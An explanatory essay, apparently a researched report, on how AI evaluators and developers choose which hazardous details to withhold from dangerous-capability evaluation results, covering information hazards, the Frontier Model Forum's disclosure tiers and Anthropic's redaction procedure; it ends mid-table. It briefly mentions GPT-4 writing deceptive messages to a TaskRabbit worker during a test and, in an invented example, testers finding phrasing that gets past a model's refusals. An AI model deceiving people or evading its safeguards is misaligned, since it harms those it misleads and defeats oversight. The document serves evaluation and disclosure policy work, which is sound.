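# How AI evaluators decide which hazardous details to leave out of published results

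## What can an evaluation report leave out, and why would it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. A tester might ask a model to find a software flaw and write code that exploits it, or to explain why a laboratory procedure with a virus keeps failing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and help with acquiring weapons. It distinguishes these tests from alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully.

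Developers run these tests on their own models. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and outside groups, such as METR and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk, also run them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders have mostly worked through a remote interface provided by the developer. That has begun to change. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attacking some of its internal monitoring systems.

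The results usually appear in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which the developer publishes to describe a model and its tests. *California SB 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, and allows them to do so in a system card.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, criticizes many model reports for lacking basic information about how the developer ran a test, what the results were and how they affected its judgment of risk. Some of these omissions are probably due to haste, since companies write the reports on tight commercial schedules, but others are deliberate.

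### Information that can do harm

The usual justification for a deliberate omission comes from philosophy. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be very specific, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which Bostrom classed as a data hazard. It can also be just an idea. Someone with the right training may need only the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb to work out the rest.

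An attention hazard is the risk created by pointing people to a harmful possibility, even if they learn no new facts. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search among countless ways of doing damage, so a publication that singles out the potent ones shortens the search. A detail can therefore be unsafe to print even if it is already on the internet. Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Visible redactions in a biology report could similarly direct an adversary to the hazardous topics.

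Bostrom catalogued these harms but explicitly declined to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Evaluators who use his terms still have to make those estimates themselves.

### From one word to the whole dataset

How much an omission matters depends on disclosure granularity, or how detailed the published information is. A harmless, invented test illustrates the levels of detail.

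Suppose baking good bread were dangerous knowledge. A company wants to know whether its model could help a beginner rescue a failed loaf, so it writes 60 questions, 15 each on ingredients, fermentation, shaping and the oven. It decides in advance that a score of 75%, the average for professional bakers, will count as "high" risk. The model gets 42 questions right, or 70%, and the company rates the risk as "moderate".

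| What the company publishes | What a reader learns | What a reader still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk level | The risk is "moderate" | How close the model came to "high", and on what evidence |
| Aggregate score | 70%, against a line of 75% | Whether the model is middling throughout, or superb at some steps and poor at others |
| Breakdown by task | Ingredients 15 of 15, shaping 14, oven 7, fermentation 6 | Whether the questions are hard, or resemble a beginner's real problems |
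| Example items | One question about a gummy loaf, with four causes to choose from, so that guessing alone earns about 25% if the rest look like it | Why the model missed the questions it missed |
| Model answers or transcripts | On eight of the nine fermentation questions it missed, the model declined to answer | Whether a different prompt or some extra training would have drawn the answers out |
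| Full method and dataset | Every question, the answer key, the prompts and the settings | Whether success at quiz questions carries over to a real kitchen |

The transcripts change the verdict because they show that the model withheld eight answers, and three more correct answers would have put it on the 75% line. The company therefore measured the model's refusals along with its ability, which readers couldn't have known from the top four rows. Real reports have the same problem. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier criticism of developers who reported results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them. The remedy is elicitation, which uses prompting, added tools or extra training to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Readers who don't know what elicitation the tester used can't tell whether a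 low score means the model lacks the ability or the tester failed to bring it out.

Leaving out even a small change of method can mislead readers. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a public benchmark about laboratory protocols but turned its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, to make them harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but unless the report explains it, readers may compare the score with published results for the original without realizing that the tests differ.

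Reports do not have to move through the levels in order, and they can fall between levels through redaction, the removal of specific passages from an otherwise published document. McCaslin and colleagues print a mock test item about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the trait and about 600 words of protocol blacked out. They leave the general structure of the task visible, along with a note that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. This lets a reader judge roughly how demanding the test is without learning anything about how to do the work.

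Evaluators can also publish less than any level in the table. Charnock and colleagues, writing about outside reviews of AI companies, include the options of publishing nothing or only the fact that a review took place. They warn that disclosing only that fact could create a false sense of security if people take a company's participation as proof that its practices are adequate.

Less detailed information can be more useful. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its raw parameter values, which may be more sensitive and less transferable. They were discussing risk models rather than test results, but the bread test slightly supports their point, since the model's refusal of eight questions matters more than the wording of any of them.

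### The hazards that evaluators listed in 2023

If the example were a virus instead of bread, each level would reveal some hazardous information. Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, described the dangers in 2023, when the field was small.

Shevlane and colleagues worried mainly that testing for dangerous capabilities would help to spread them. Results alone could do this by showing that a new offensive technology works, which could draw money into weapons programmes. They recalled a remark that the most valuable secret of the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Someone could also train a model on a test dataset and so give it the skill that the test measures. Elicitation techniques could help a bad actor to get the same behaviour out of a similar model. Shevlane and colleagues urged most caution with techniques that had taken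 creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment to find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* repeats the point about elicitation, and separates methods that draw out more dangerous capabilities from methods that only test for them. The last concern Shevlane and colleagues raised was models that researchers deliberately train to be dangerous in order to study them. They compared the more inventive work of this kind to gain-of-function research in virology.

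A second hazard was competition, since a developer that sees a rival's strong scores before release may rush out its own model and spend less time on safety. The authors suggested a possible policy under which developers would promptly warn each other of unexpected or important alignment problems, usually with only a high-level account of how they had trained the model. Developers would say less about dangerous capabilities. They would report that a model had passed certain thresholds, set high enough to avoid sharing granular information, and would share more at deployment.

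Published tests can also stop working. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, or a developer deliberately trains on them, the model will pass without being any safer. The paper therefore suggested keeping some tests private. The remaining hazard it described was harm during the test itself, which has little to do with publication. It gave the example of an evaluation in which GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit.

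These hazards were all predictions, and the list contains no case of a published evaluation that helped an attacker. The same paper recommended that developers set up processes for reporting results to outsiders, so it clearly did not treat the hazards as a reason to report nothing.

### Five reasons for withholding

The 2023 list already mixes the danger of misuse with the need to keep a test usable, and later documents add more reasons. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic lists together its grounds for redacting risk reports, which are legal compliance (including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The California law permits redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws. The Frontier Model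 Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts details by audience in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). It gives misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards as joint reasons for keeping certain training data private.

Leaving aside privacy and the developer's own cybersecurity, five reasons do most of the work, and the bread test helps to pull them apart.

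The first reason is the risk of misuse, meaning that a reader could do harm with the detail. An evaluator can give this reason honestly only if someone has read the passage and judged what a hostile reader would gain from it. A hostile reader would gain nothing from a passage about bread, so the reason would not apply there.

The other four reasons would still apply. The company would want to keep its 60 questions out of training data, because a model that has seen the answer key can score 100% without understanding fermentation. It might treat its prompts or training methods as trade secrets. It might have licensed the questions from a baking school under a contract that forbids publication. A government could also classify the results, and the company would have to comply regardless of its own view of the danger.

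National security omissions are hard to categorize, since officials often classify information because they think it dangerous. In those cases the officials have judged the hazard, and the evaluator is following a rule. The term "information hazard" can also cause confusion. Bostrom's definition covers a firm's loss of its secrets to a competitor, which he lists as an "intellectual property hazard", but evaluators nearly always use the term to mean danger to the public, which excludes trade secrets.

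An omission can have several of these reasons. A private set of virology questions may be dangerous to publish, useless as a test once published, and the property of the company that paid for it. It still matters which reasons apply, because they stop applying at different times. A developer can publish a question bank once it retires the test, and a contract may lapse, but a working protocol for a pathogen stays dangerous. The reasons also require different checks. A biologist can judge whether a redacted paragraph would help an attacker, but has no special knowledge of whether it would help a competitor.

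### The cost of silence

Whatever the reason for leaving details out, readers become less able to judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's policy has a useful test for when this loss is serious. A report counts as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions. Readers then have to take the company's word for its safety claims, even though it wants to sell the model.

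McCaslin and colleagues point to industries where that went badly. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, which McCaslin's group cites as a reason for firms to show their work. Shevlane and colleagues use the same case to explain why some tests should stay private, since a firm that knows the test can build its product to pass. Both arguments are right, which is part of why it is hard to decide what to publish.

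*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post by a backer of ARC Evals (the group that later became METR), estimates that the benefits of publishing capability results are five to ten times greater than the harm from faster AI progress. The post calls this estimate "a wild guess". Responding to people who feared that publishing would speed up AI development, it argues that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, that governments respond largely to what models can do, and that published results mostly inform outsiders, since people inside the field already have a good feel for the models. The estimate leaves out the main hazard in biology, a reader who wants a recipe, so it cannot justify publishing one. It better supports publishing scores, breakdowns and an honest account of what a model does badly.

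How much to disclose also depends on the claim. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum think a developer should disclose more when it says that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because there is less to hide and outsiders have more need to check. Such claims, including a "moderate" that conceals eight refusals, are hard to establish. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concedes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

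## Which criteria separate publishable from hazardous detail?

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's brief on reporting tiers offered evaluators guidance on judging which biological details would help an attacker. The guidance came out of expert discussions that the Forum held and describes the preliminary thinking of member companies, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers three kinds of test: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks; red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to get harmful output from a model; and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

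The preliminary version of the tiers is still the only one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists new briefs up to the end of July 2026, but no revised tiers and no equivalent for cyber tests. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), about testing models in several languages for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, still links to the 2025 tiers.

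### What goes in each tier

An asterisk in the table marks a category whose tier can change with the result of the test.

| Tier | Who receives the information | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods for public benchmarks; participant profiles; models tested\*; task examples\*; analysis methodology\*; key high-level findings\*; results on public benchmarks; study limitations |
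| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; model enhancements\* |
| 3 | Private recipients who need it to act, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security body | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

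Tier 1 would give the public roughly what a short scientific paper contains. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to name the general field, and perhaps a subfield such as virology, and to describe the type of test. For a benchmark, they should publish one example question with hazardous details redacted, such as the name of the virus. For a study with human participants, they should describe the participants' biology training and experience with the model. They should also publish the model's accuracy, human scores for comparison, and a general risk level before and after safeguards. If the benchmark is already public, the Forum wants its methods and results reported in full.

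The threat models in Tier 2 describe in detail who might attack, with what and by what route. "Model enhancements" is the Forum's term for elicitation, and includes scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. Tier 2 also holds detailed methods, especially innovative ones. The Forum would keep the methods of uplift studies in Tier 2 or Tier 3, although it puts the profile of the participants in Tier 1.

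Information about a vulnerability belongs in Tier 3 when it shows how to exploit a particular model by a particular method. A warning that some model is exploitable, without those details, can go in Tier 2. The Forum would allow wider release of the details after the vulnerability is fixed or a set period has passed. The Tier 3 training data is any data a developer used to make its model better at a biology benchmark. Private datasets include the test questions.

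What evaluators disclose can depend on the results in ten of the table's 18 categories. Eight are marked with an asterisk. The other two are in the footnotes, which allow evaluators to withhold the subfield, or describe participants only vaguely, if the findings call for it. As a general guide, the Forum says that if a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like the overall risk level.

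As a precautionary default, the Forum advises evaluators to share information more widely only when they have "high confidence" that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. An evaluator who is unsure should choose the narrower audience.

Taken literally, that standard would leave nothing in Tier 1. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) found no clear line between dangerous and harmless biology, and observed that even a benign discovery about how a common drug works could help someone defeat the drug. The Forum's own entries are less strict than its default. It describes the hazards of Tier 1 as "minimal" rather than absent, and recommends naming a publicly available model even though this may increase the hazard, because outside security experts can then help. In these entries, the Forum weighs risks against benefits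 while favoring caution.

Lewis and colleagues defend some bias toward caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. They also describe a case where caution backfired. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. This severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment, and it delayed the research needed to judge how much secrecy was warranted. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less unusual than reported and that their antitoxin results contradicted the original ones.

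### Six criteria behind the tiers

The Forum sorts kinds of information and gives its reasons for each entry, but it never lists its criteria. Six criteria account for most of its choices. The Forum states three of them for at least some entries, and the other three are inferred from how it sorted the information.

| Criterion | Definition | Basis in the Forum's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much damage the misuse would do if it succeeded | Stated, for threat models and findings |
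| Specificity | How far the detail would take a reader toward carrying out the harm | Inferred from the repeated split between "high-level" and detailed information |
| Novelty | How much the detail adds to what that reader could already find | Inferred from the exemption for public benchmarks |
| Fixability | Whether anyone can remove the weakness, and how soon | Stated, for model vulnerabilities |
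| Value to defenders | How much the detail helps people to prevent, detect or treat the harm | Stated for some entries, but never as a general test |
| Reversibility | Whether the publisher could undo a release that turned out to be a mistake | Inferred from the precautionary default |

The Forum recommends sharing less about a threat model the more severe the threat, and keeping the worst ones mostly private even within trusted networks, but it gives no scale for severity. Lewis and colleagues show how one might judge severity by comparing the botulinum toxin with a 2001 experiment in which Australian researchers modified the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. Toxins are hard to spread widely, so the worst plausible use of the toxin was as a new weapon of terror. The worst plausible use of the mousepox result was to make a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop,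 so publishing it needed a stronger justification. Evaluators also have to consider who could carry out the attack, because the same information can be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state and useless to a lone terrorist without a laboratory.

The Forum's treatment of specificity is weakest where it uses "high-level" almost as a synonym for "safe". Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle, in which a piece matters less when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish. By that measure, a one-line hint about the hardest step could do more harm than ten pages about an easy one. McCaslin and colleagues come closer to the right test when they give, as an example of a hazard, detailed information on accomplishing "critical parts of the attack chain".

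Novelty also depends on the reader. Lewis and colleagues would reserve the highest level of concern for information that adds significantly to the already widely available capacity for harm. Publishing an easily discovered fact mostly helps defenders if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already. If the attackers are many and unskilled, most of them might never discover it on their own.

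AI is making it harder to judge which details are hazardous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that advanced models may increasingly be able to approximate restricted biological tools from published papers, documentation, benchmark datasets and open-source software. An evaluator can no longer assume that only a specialist could assemble scattered public facts. But withholding something that an AI agent can rebuild in an afternoon adds very little safety. The Forum's 2025 tiers include no method for checking which of these concerns applies to a given detail, though an evaluator could test it by asking a current model to reconstruct the missing passage from public sources.

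The fixability criterion comes from computer security, where publishing a flaw puts pressure on the vendor and prompts users to install the patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed this reasoning too readily. In their account, whether publication favours attackers or defenders depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the knowledge anyway. A way around a hosted model's refusals is fixable because the developer controls the only copy, but the same method is much harder to fix in a model whose weights anyone can download. If the published detail is a fact about a pathogen, there may be no fix for years.

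The Forum cites value to defenders as its reason for naming public models, and for sharing elicitation methods within trusted networks so that others can reproduce the results. Lewis and colleagues propose a more general principle, that information should be disclosed in the way that gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. This is hard to apply because the same fact often helps both. Their example is research from 2011 that made bird flu spread between mammals in the laboratory. Knowing the mutations would help health agencies watch for them in wild strains, but it would also help someone build the virus. Similarly, a results table showing that an AI model's safeguards are weakest in one language could help the developer repair them, but also help an attacker choose which language to use.

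The Forum never discusses reversibility, but its default makes little sense without it. A company can later publish a passage it wrongly withheld, but it cannot take back one it wrongly published. This difference is smaller than it looks, because withholding information even temporarily may also do irreversible harm. The hazard can also change after release. Lewis and colleagues give the example of published genomes, which become more dangerous as it gets easier to synthesize organisms from them, and they recommend judging the forecast hazard as well as the present one.

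Nothing in the brief explains how to combine the criteria when they conflict, as they do over a severe, specific and widely known fact. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more demanding procedure. Before restricting anything, a committee would complete a five-part form covering:

- who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect
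- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
- the level of disclosure chosen
- a date or condition for reconsidering

If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict, whereas the Forum asks for confidence before release. Navaie worries that without such a procedure, a hazard exception becomes a cover for "selective opacity". The form would add work, and nobody has yet shown that committees using it reach better decisions. But the third part covers whether a small cut would make the rest of a passage safe, a question the Forum's categories tend to omit.

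### One benchmark, sorted twice

In an invented example of how the tiers work, a company writes 200 private questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It sets the danger threshold at 65%, or 130 correct answers, the average score of working virologists. Its testers spend 40 hours improving their prompts and give the model a tool for searching the scientific literature.

The first model gets 82 questions right, or 41%. A year later a second model gets 142 right, or 71%, and the testers find a way of phrasing requests that gets past its refusals. The company publishes each report on the day it releases the model.

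| Element | First model: 41%, below the threshold | Second model: 71%, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Tier 1, with the virologists' average | Tier 1 for the "high" risk level; the exact score may move to Tier 2 |
| General method: 200 expert-written troubleshooting questions | Tier 1 | Tier 1, perhaps without the word "virology" |
| Scores by topic, with interpretation | Tier 2, with a summary in Tier 1 | Tier 2, with little or no public summary |
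| Elicitation in outline: 40 hours and a search tool | Tier 1, under a footnote's exception | Tier 1 or Tier 2 |
| The actual prompts | Tier 2 | Tier 2 or Tier 3 |
| Sample question about a harmless virus | Tier 1, with the model's answer | Tier 1; the answer may move to Tier 2 |
| Sample question about a dangerous virus | Tier 1 with the hazardous parts blacked out; Tier 2 or Tier 3 in full | The same |
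| Phrasing that gets past refusals | None found | Tier 3 until the company fixes it |
| All 200 questions | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

Several of these placements are judgment calls. The Forum generally recommends publishing accuracy figures but allows researchers to publish only the overall risk level when a model crosses a threshold, so the 71% could be published or withheld. Publishing it seems right because the figure wouldn't help an attacker with any experiment, and the word "high" already reveals that the model is capable. There is a stronger case for withholding the topic scores, because they would show which laboratory problems the model solves best.

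A question about a dangerous virus contains the same information whether the model answers it well or badly, so its hazard does not depend on the score. The Forum nevertheless puts an asterisk on task examples. The asterisk probably applies to examples printed with answers, since a strong model's answer may be a correct protocol and a weak model's answer is more likely to be wrong. A model's failure on a question does not make the full question safe to publish, and publishing it also lets later models train on it.

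The Forum's brief gives conflicting advice on whether to name the model in the second report. In its entry on models tested, the Forum recommends naming the model if the results offer no dangerous insight or if the model is already public. In its discussion of results, it advises against publishing which model was tested if that model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. The model in the second report is public and has such a weakness, so both recommendations apply. In any case, a university group comparing ten models can withhold a name, but a company cannot leave a model's name out of that model's own report, so it can only withhold the finding.

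Results close to the threshold cause a different problem. Suppose the second model had answered 126 questions correctly, or 63%. If the 200 questions are a random sample of the problems that matter, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the model's true ability could easily be above 65%. Four more correct answers would have moved the report into the column with less disclosure. The Forum discusses models that lack the capability and models that cross the threshold, but leaves the large uncertain region between them to the evaluator.

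### What readers can infer from a gap

Under this scheme, the public learns least about the most dangerous models. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, call the wider pattern an "evidential inversion" because more consequential claims come with a stronger expectation of disclosure in most of machine learning, but often with a weaker one in frontier AI safety. Some of that inversion is unavoidable in biology, where a correct protocol is the best evidence that a model is dangerous but is too hazardous to publish.

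Omissions that depend on the result also leak information. Suppose one test in ten produces a result that makes the subfield too sensitive to name, and evaluators always omit the subfield in those cases. Suppose they also omit it from a fifth of the other reports for unrelated reasons, such as contracts or haste. Readers who notice the gap should raise their estimate of the chance of a sensitive result from 10% to about 36% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2)). If evaluators never omitted the subfield for other reasons, readers could be certain that the result was sensitive. Readers can easily spot such gaps by comparing a report with last year's version.

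The Forum does not reply to this objection directly, but it would still publish the overall risk level, which partly addresses it. A company following the tiers would announce that its model had crossed a threshold, so nobody would need to deduce it. The objection still applies to finer signals, such as a missing subfield or a topic that has disappeared from a breakdown.

A company could remove these problems by choosing the level of detail before the test and keeping to it whatever the result. That level would have to be safe in the worst case, so readers would learn less about harmless models. This loss looks small for subfields and overall scores, which are rarely dangerous, but would be large for transcripts. Lewis and colleagues also favour early decisions, because a public argument over whether to suppress a finding reveals to bad actors which approaches the experts fear.

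### Proving that a model can't do something

Some experts want more disclosure in every category in the table when a developer makes an "inability safety claim", the Forum's term for a claim that a model lacks a capability. The Forum does not recommend the extra disclosure, and the table has no separate version for such claims.

Their point that outsiders need to check such claims is sound. Their other point, that there is less to hide, is partly circular, because it assumes that the capability is absent, which is what the outsiders want to check. If the testers elicited the model poorly, a reassuring report may describe a dangerous model, and its details might help a more skilful reader find what the testers missed. The test questions also stay hazardous however badly the model did. If evaluators are to be more open about what a model can't do, they should therefore publish more about scores,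 elicitation and transcripts of failure, but no more than usual about the questions.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with limits on what a paper can claim based on who can see its evidence. Public evidence could fully support a safety claim, while evidence shown only to a confidential panel or approved auditors could support a qualified one. If the evidence is too sensitive even for confidential review, the authors could mention the result as context but could not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

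Unlike the Forum, which adjusts disclosure to the result, this proposal limits what a company may claim according to how much it discloses. It is the better safeguard against unearned reassurance, because a company that discloses nothing can claim very little. It works less well for alarming results, because the same limit would apply to a claim that a model has crossed a threshold. A genuine warning could then be discounted because the proof was too dangerous to share. A company's warning might be self-interested, though, since claiming to have built a dangerously capable model can also be good advertising.

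### Elicitation, trade secrets and the default

To check a claim that a model can't do something, a reader most needs to know how hard the testers tried to make it do so. The Forum puts that information in Tier 2. According to its footnotes, many experts argued for publishing elicitation methods, but there was "not sufficient consensus". The opposing concern is that a published technique would draw attention to dangerous abilities and help malicious users elicit them.

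The Forum's compromise is to publish more general information, such as the number of hours spent or the general principle, such as tool use. This is useful but gives little detail. A figure of forty hours, for example, would not show whether a specialist or a newcomer did the work. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a fuller public description of elicitation, along with an example question.

The Forum also applied the precautionary default to its own dispute. Many experts favoured publication, but others did not, so the information went to the narrower tier. Requiring consensus for release lets whoever is most worried block it. That may be right for a laboratory protocol, where the worst outcome is very bad. It is harder to defend for prompting methods, which range from asking a model to reason step by step to months of specialized training on biological data, and differ enormously in sensitivity.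 Splitting the category would probably have settled more than half the disagreement.

Another difficulty is that the Forum puts commercial secrets in the same tiers as dangerous material. Tier 2 contains methods and datasets that are too sensitive "or proprietary" to publish, and Tier 3 contains "private or proprietary" datasets. Readers therefore can't tell from a benchmark's Tier 3 label alone whether it is dangerous or commercially valuable. The criteria of severity and novelty don't apply to trade secrets.

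The Forum offers two caveats. A developer may wish to announce that it excluded certain material, such as virology, from the training data. Evaluators may also sometimes share private datasets with trusted networks to help with safety assessments, which loosens the brief's statement elsewhere that nobody should share Tier 3 material even within those networks. Neither caveat requires the evaluator to explain a particular omission. Charnock and colleagues discuss a rule that would let a developer redact findings on several grounds, but never merely because they were unfavourable. The tiers include no such rule, though it matters more here than in most schemes because a result that crosses a danger threshold is both hazardous and embarrassing.

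### Who decides what "high-level" means?

Much of the scheme depends on terms that reasonable people could apply differently, such as "high-level", "trusted", "decision relevant" and a "significant" increase in risk. The brief does not name anyone to settle these disputes or require evaluators to write down their reasoning. The Forum describes the guidelines as "general rather than absolute", concedes that people may disagree with its categories, and calls for regular review as models advance.

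"Trusted networks" have since become a little more concrete. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that member companies have shared material on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities under a confidential agreement. This material includes collections of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The Forum was still planning to extend the arrangement to other AI companies and to build further channels for governments and others where needed. A company's competitors may therefore have an established way to get a Tier 2 detail, while a university biologist, who would also be allowed to see it under the tiers, has to rely on personal contacts.

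*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also reports support among its participants for sharing general insights broadly and details narrowly, but some of them suggested matching the information to each recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. Different bodies could then receive different threat models. This fits real institutions better than a single scale of trust, since a health agency and a cyber agency can be equally trustworthy but need quite different information.

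By July 2026 the Forum was describing private tests for weapons and advanced cyber risks as "increasingly standard", and it listed standardized disclosure norms among the work still to do. It wants openness about methods and aggregate results, with sensitive items kept private. It also wants each evaluation to have a datasheet covering the threat model, the comparison baseline and any handling constraints. The datasheets would help readers compare reports, provided companies fill them in at similar levels of detail.

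Some of the vagueness may be deliberate. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the organization publishes material there only after careful review by domain experts, because writing about biological threats can itself create hazards. A precise public list of the most important details would help anyone planning an attack as well as evaluators. That risk does not excuse leaving out the procedure, because a company could publish who applies the criteria and who can overrule them without revealing anything about biology.

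## How do AI companies decide what to redact, and what does the law allow?

Anthropic has described how a risk assessment gets from first draft to publication more fully than its main rivals have. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the procedure for Risk Reports, which the company issues every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. Risk Reports are separate from system cards, which are published with new models.

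### From the first draft to the public version

Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and write the draft. The company then asks its staff for comments, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's development and deployment plans.

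They then send their decision, the report and the staff comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect some of its directors. The board and the trust usually just receive the report, but they have to approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create.

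None of these steps is explicitly a hazard review, meaning a check before publication of whether a document could help someone cause harm. The staff comments are mainly about whether the analysis is sound. The policy does not specify who proposes a redaction, whether a biologist reads the passage first, or who settles a disagreement about it. The chief executive and the officer presumably also approve the public version, but the policy mentions only their approval of the report. Anthropic may well have people who do this work, but an outsider can't tell from the policy who they are or what standard they apply.

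The procedure produces three versions of the report. At least 200 employees receive the complete text, all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version, and the public receives a third version. Until July 2026, the policy promised the complete text to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information that is important to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company.

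That change matters because the policy relies on those employees as a check. They can compare the complete report with the public one and object if the public one leaves out too much. They can also report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and they don't have to report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Two hundred people is still a large group to see the complete report, although the policy doesn't say how the company picks them.

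Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version. It promises only to "aim to give a brief justification", and warns that many justifications will be very high-level. The duty to disclose redactions is new in version 3.4 of the policy, though the company says its previous Risk Report already met it. The policy's change log describes the duty more loosely, as disclosing "at a high level" when the company makes redactions. A single notice at the front of the report might satisfy that wording, but not the main text.

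A marked redaction is useful even without a stated reason, since readers can see where the gap is and ask about it. But the promise to mark redactions only covers material that the company removes from a finished report. If the experts never put a topic breakdown or a prompt into the draft, there is no redaction to mark. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the 186 pages that Anthropic published in August 2026, which included some alarming facts the company could have withheld. He approved on the condition that Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it", which the redaction rule can't rule out.

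### Four grounds, and room for a fifth

The policy says its grounds for redaction "include but are not limited to" legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, so the company could redact for another reason without breaking its own rules.

Only the public safety ground for redaction is directly about hazard. The legal compliance ground overlaps with it where national security is at stake, but also covers contracts with other companies. The intellectual property ground covers trade secrets and "other confidential business information", which could describe much of what happens inside an AI company. The policy's introduction mentions training methods and the organizations Anthropic works with as examples of what the company will redact, and neither is mainly a danger to the public.

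The public safety ground is broad enough to cover almost any technical fact about a dangerous capability. It applies to information that "could be exploited to cause harm", with no mention of how severe the harm would be, how much the detail would add to what is already public, or how much defenders would lose if it were withheld. The main limit the company sets on itself is a promise to aim to minimize redactions.

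GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, judged Risk Reports valuable for transparency in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review could reduce that reliance. It is compulsory for some heavily redacted reports and whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, though a requested review may be private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.

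### What the other companies promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each published a safety framework in 2025. The table compares them on publication.

| Framework | What the company undertakes to publish | What it may withhold | Who decides on redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | For major deployments, the scope of testing, the capability results and the reasons for deploying; also the safeguards, if the model crosses the "High" threshold | Results and safeguards, where necessary, for reasons such as safety or intellectual property | Not stated |
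| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | No firm promise of a public report; it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious unmitigated risk | Proprietary and sensitive information | Not stated |
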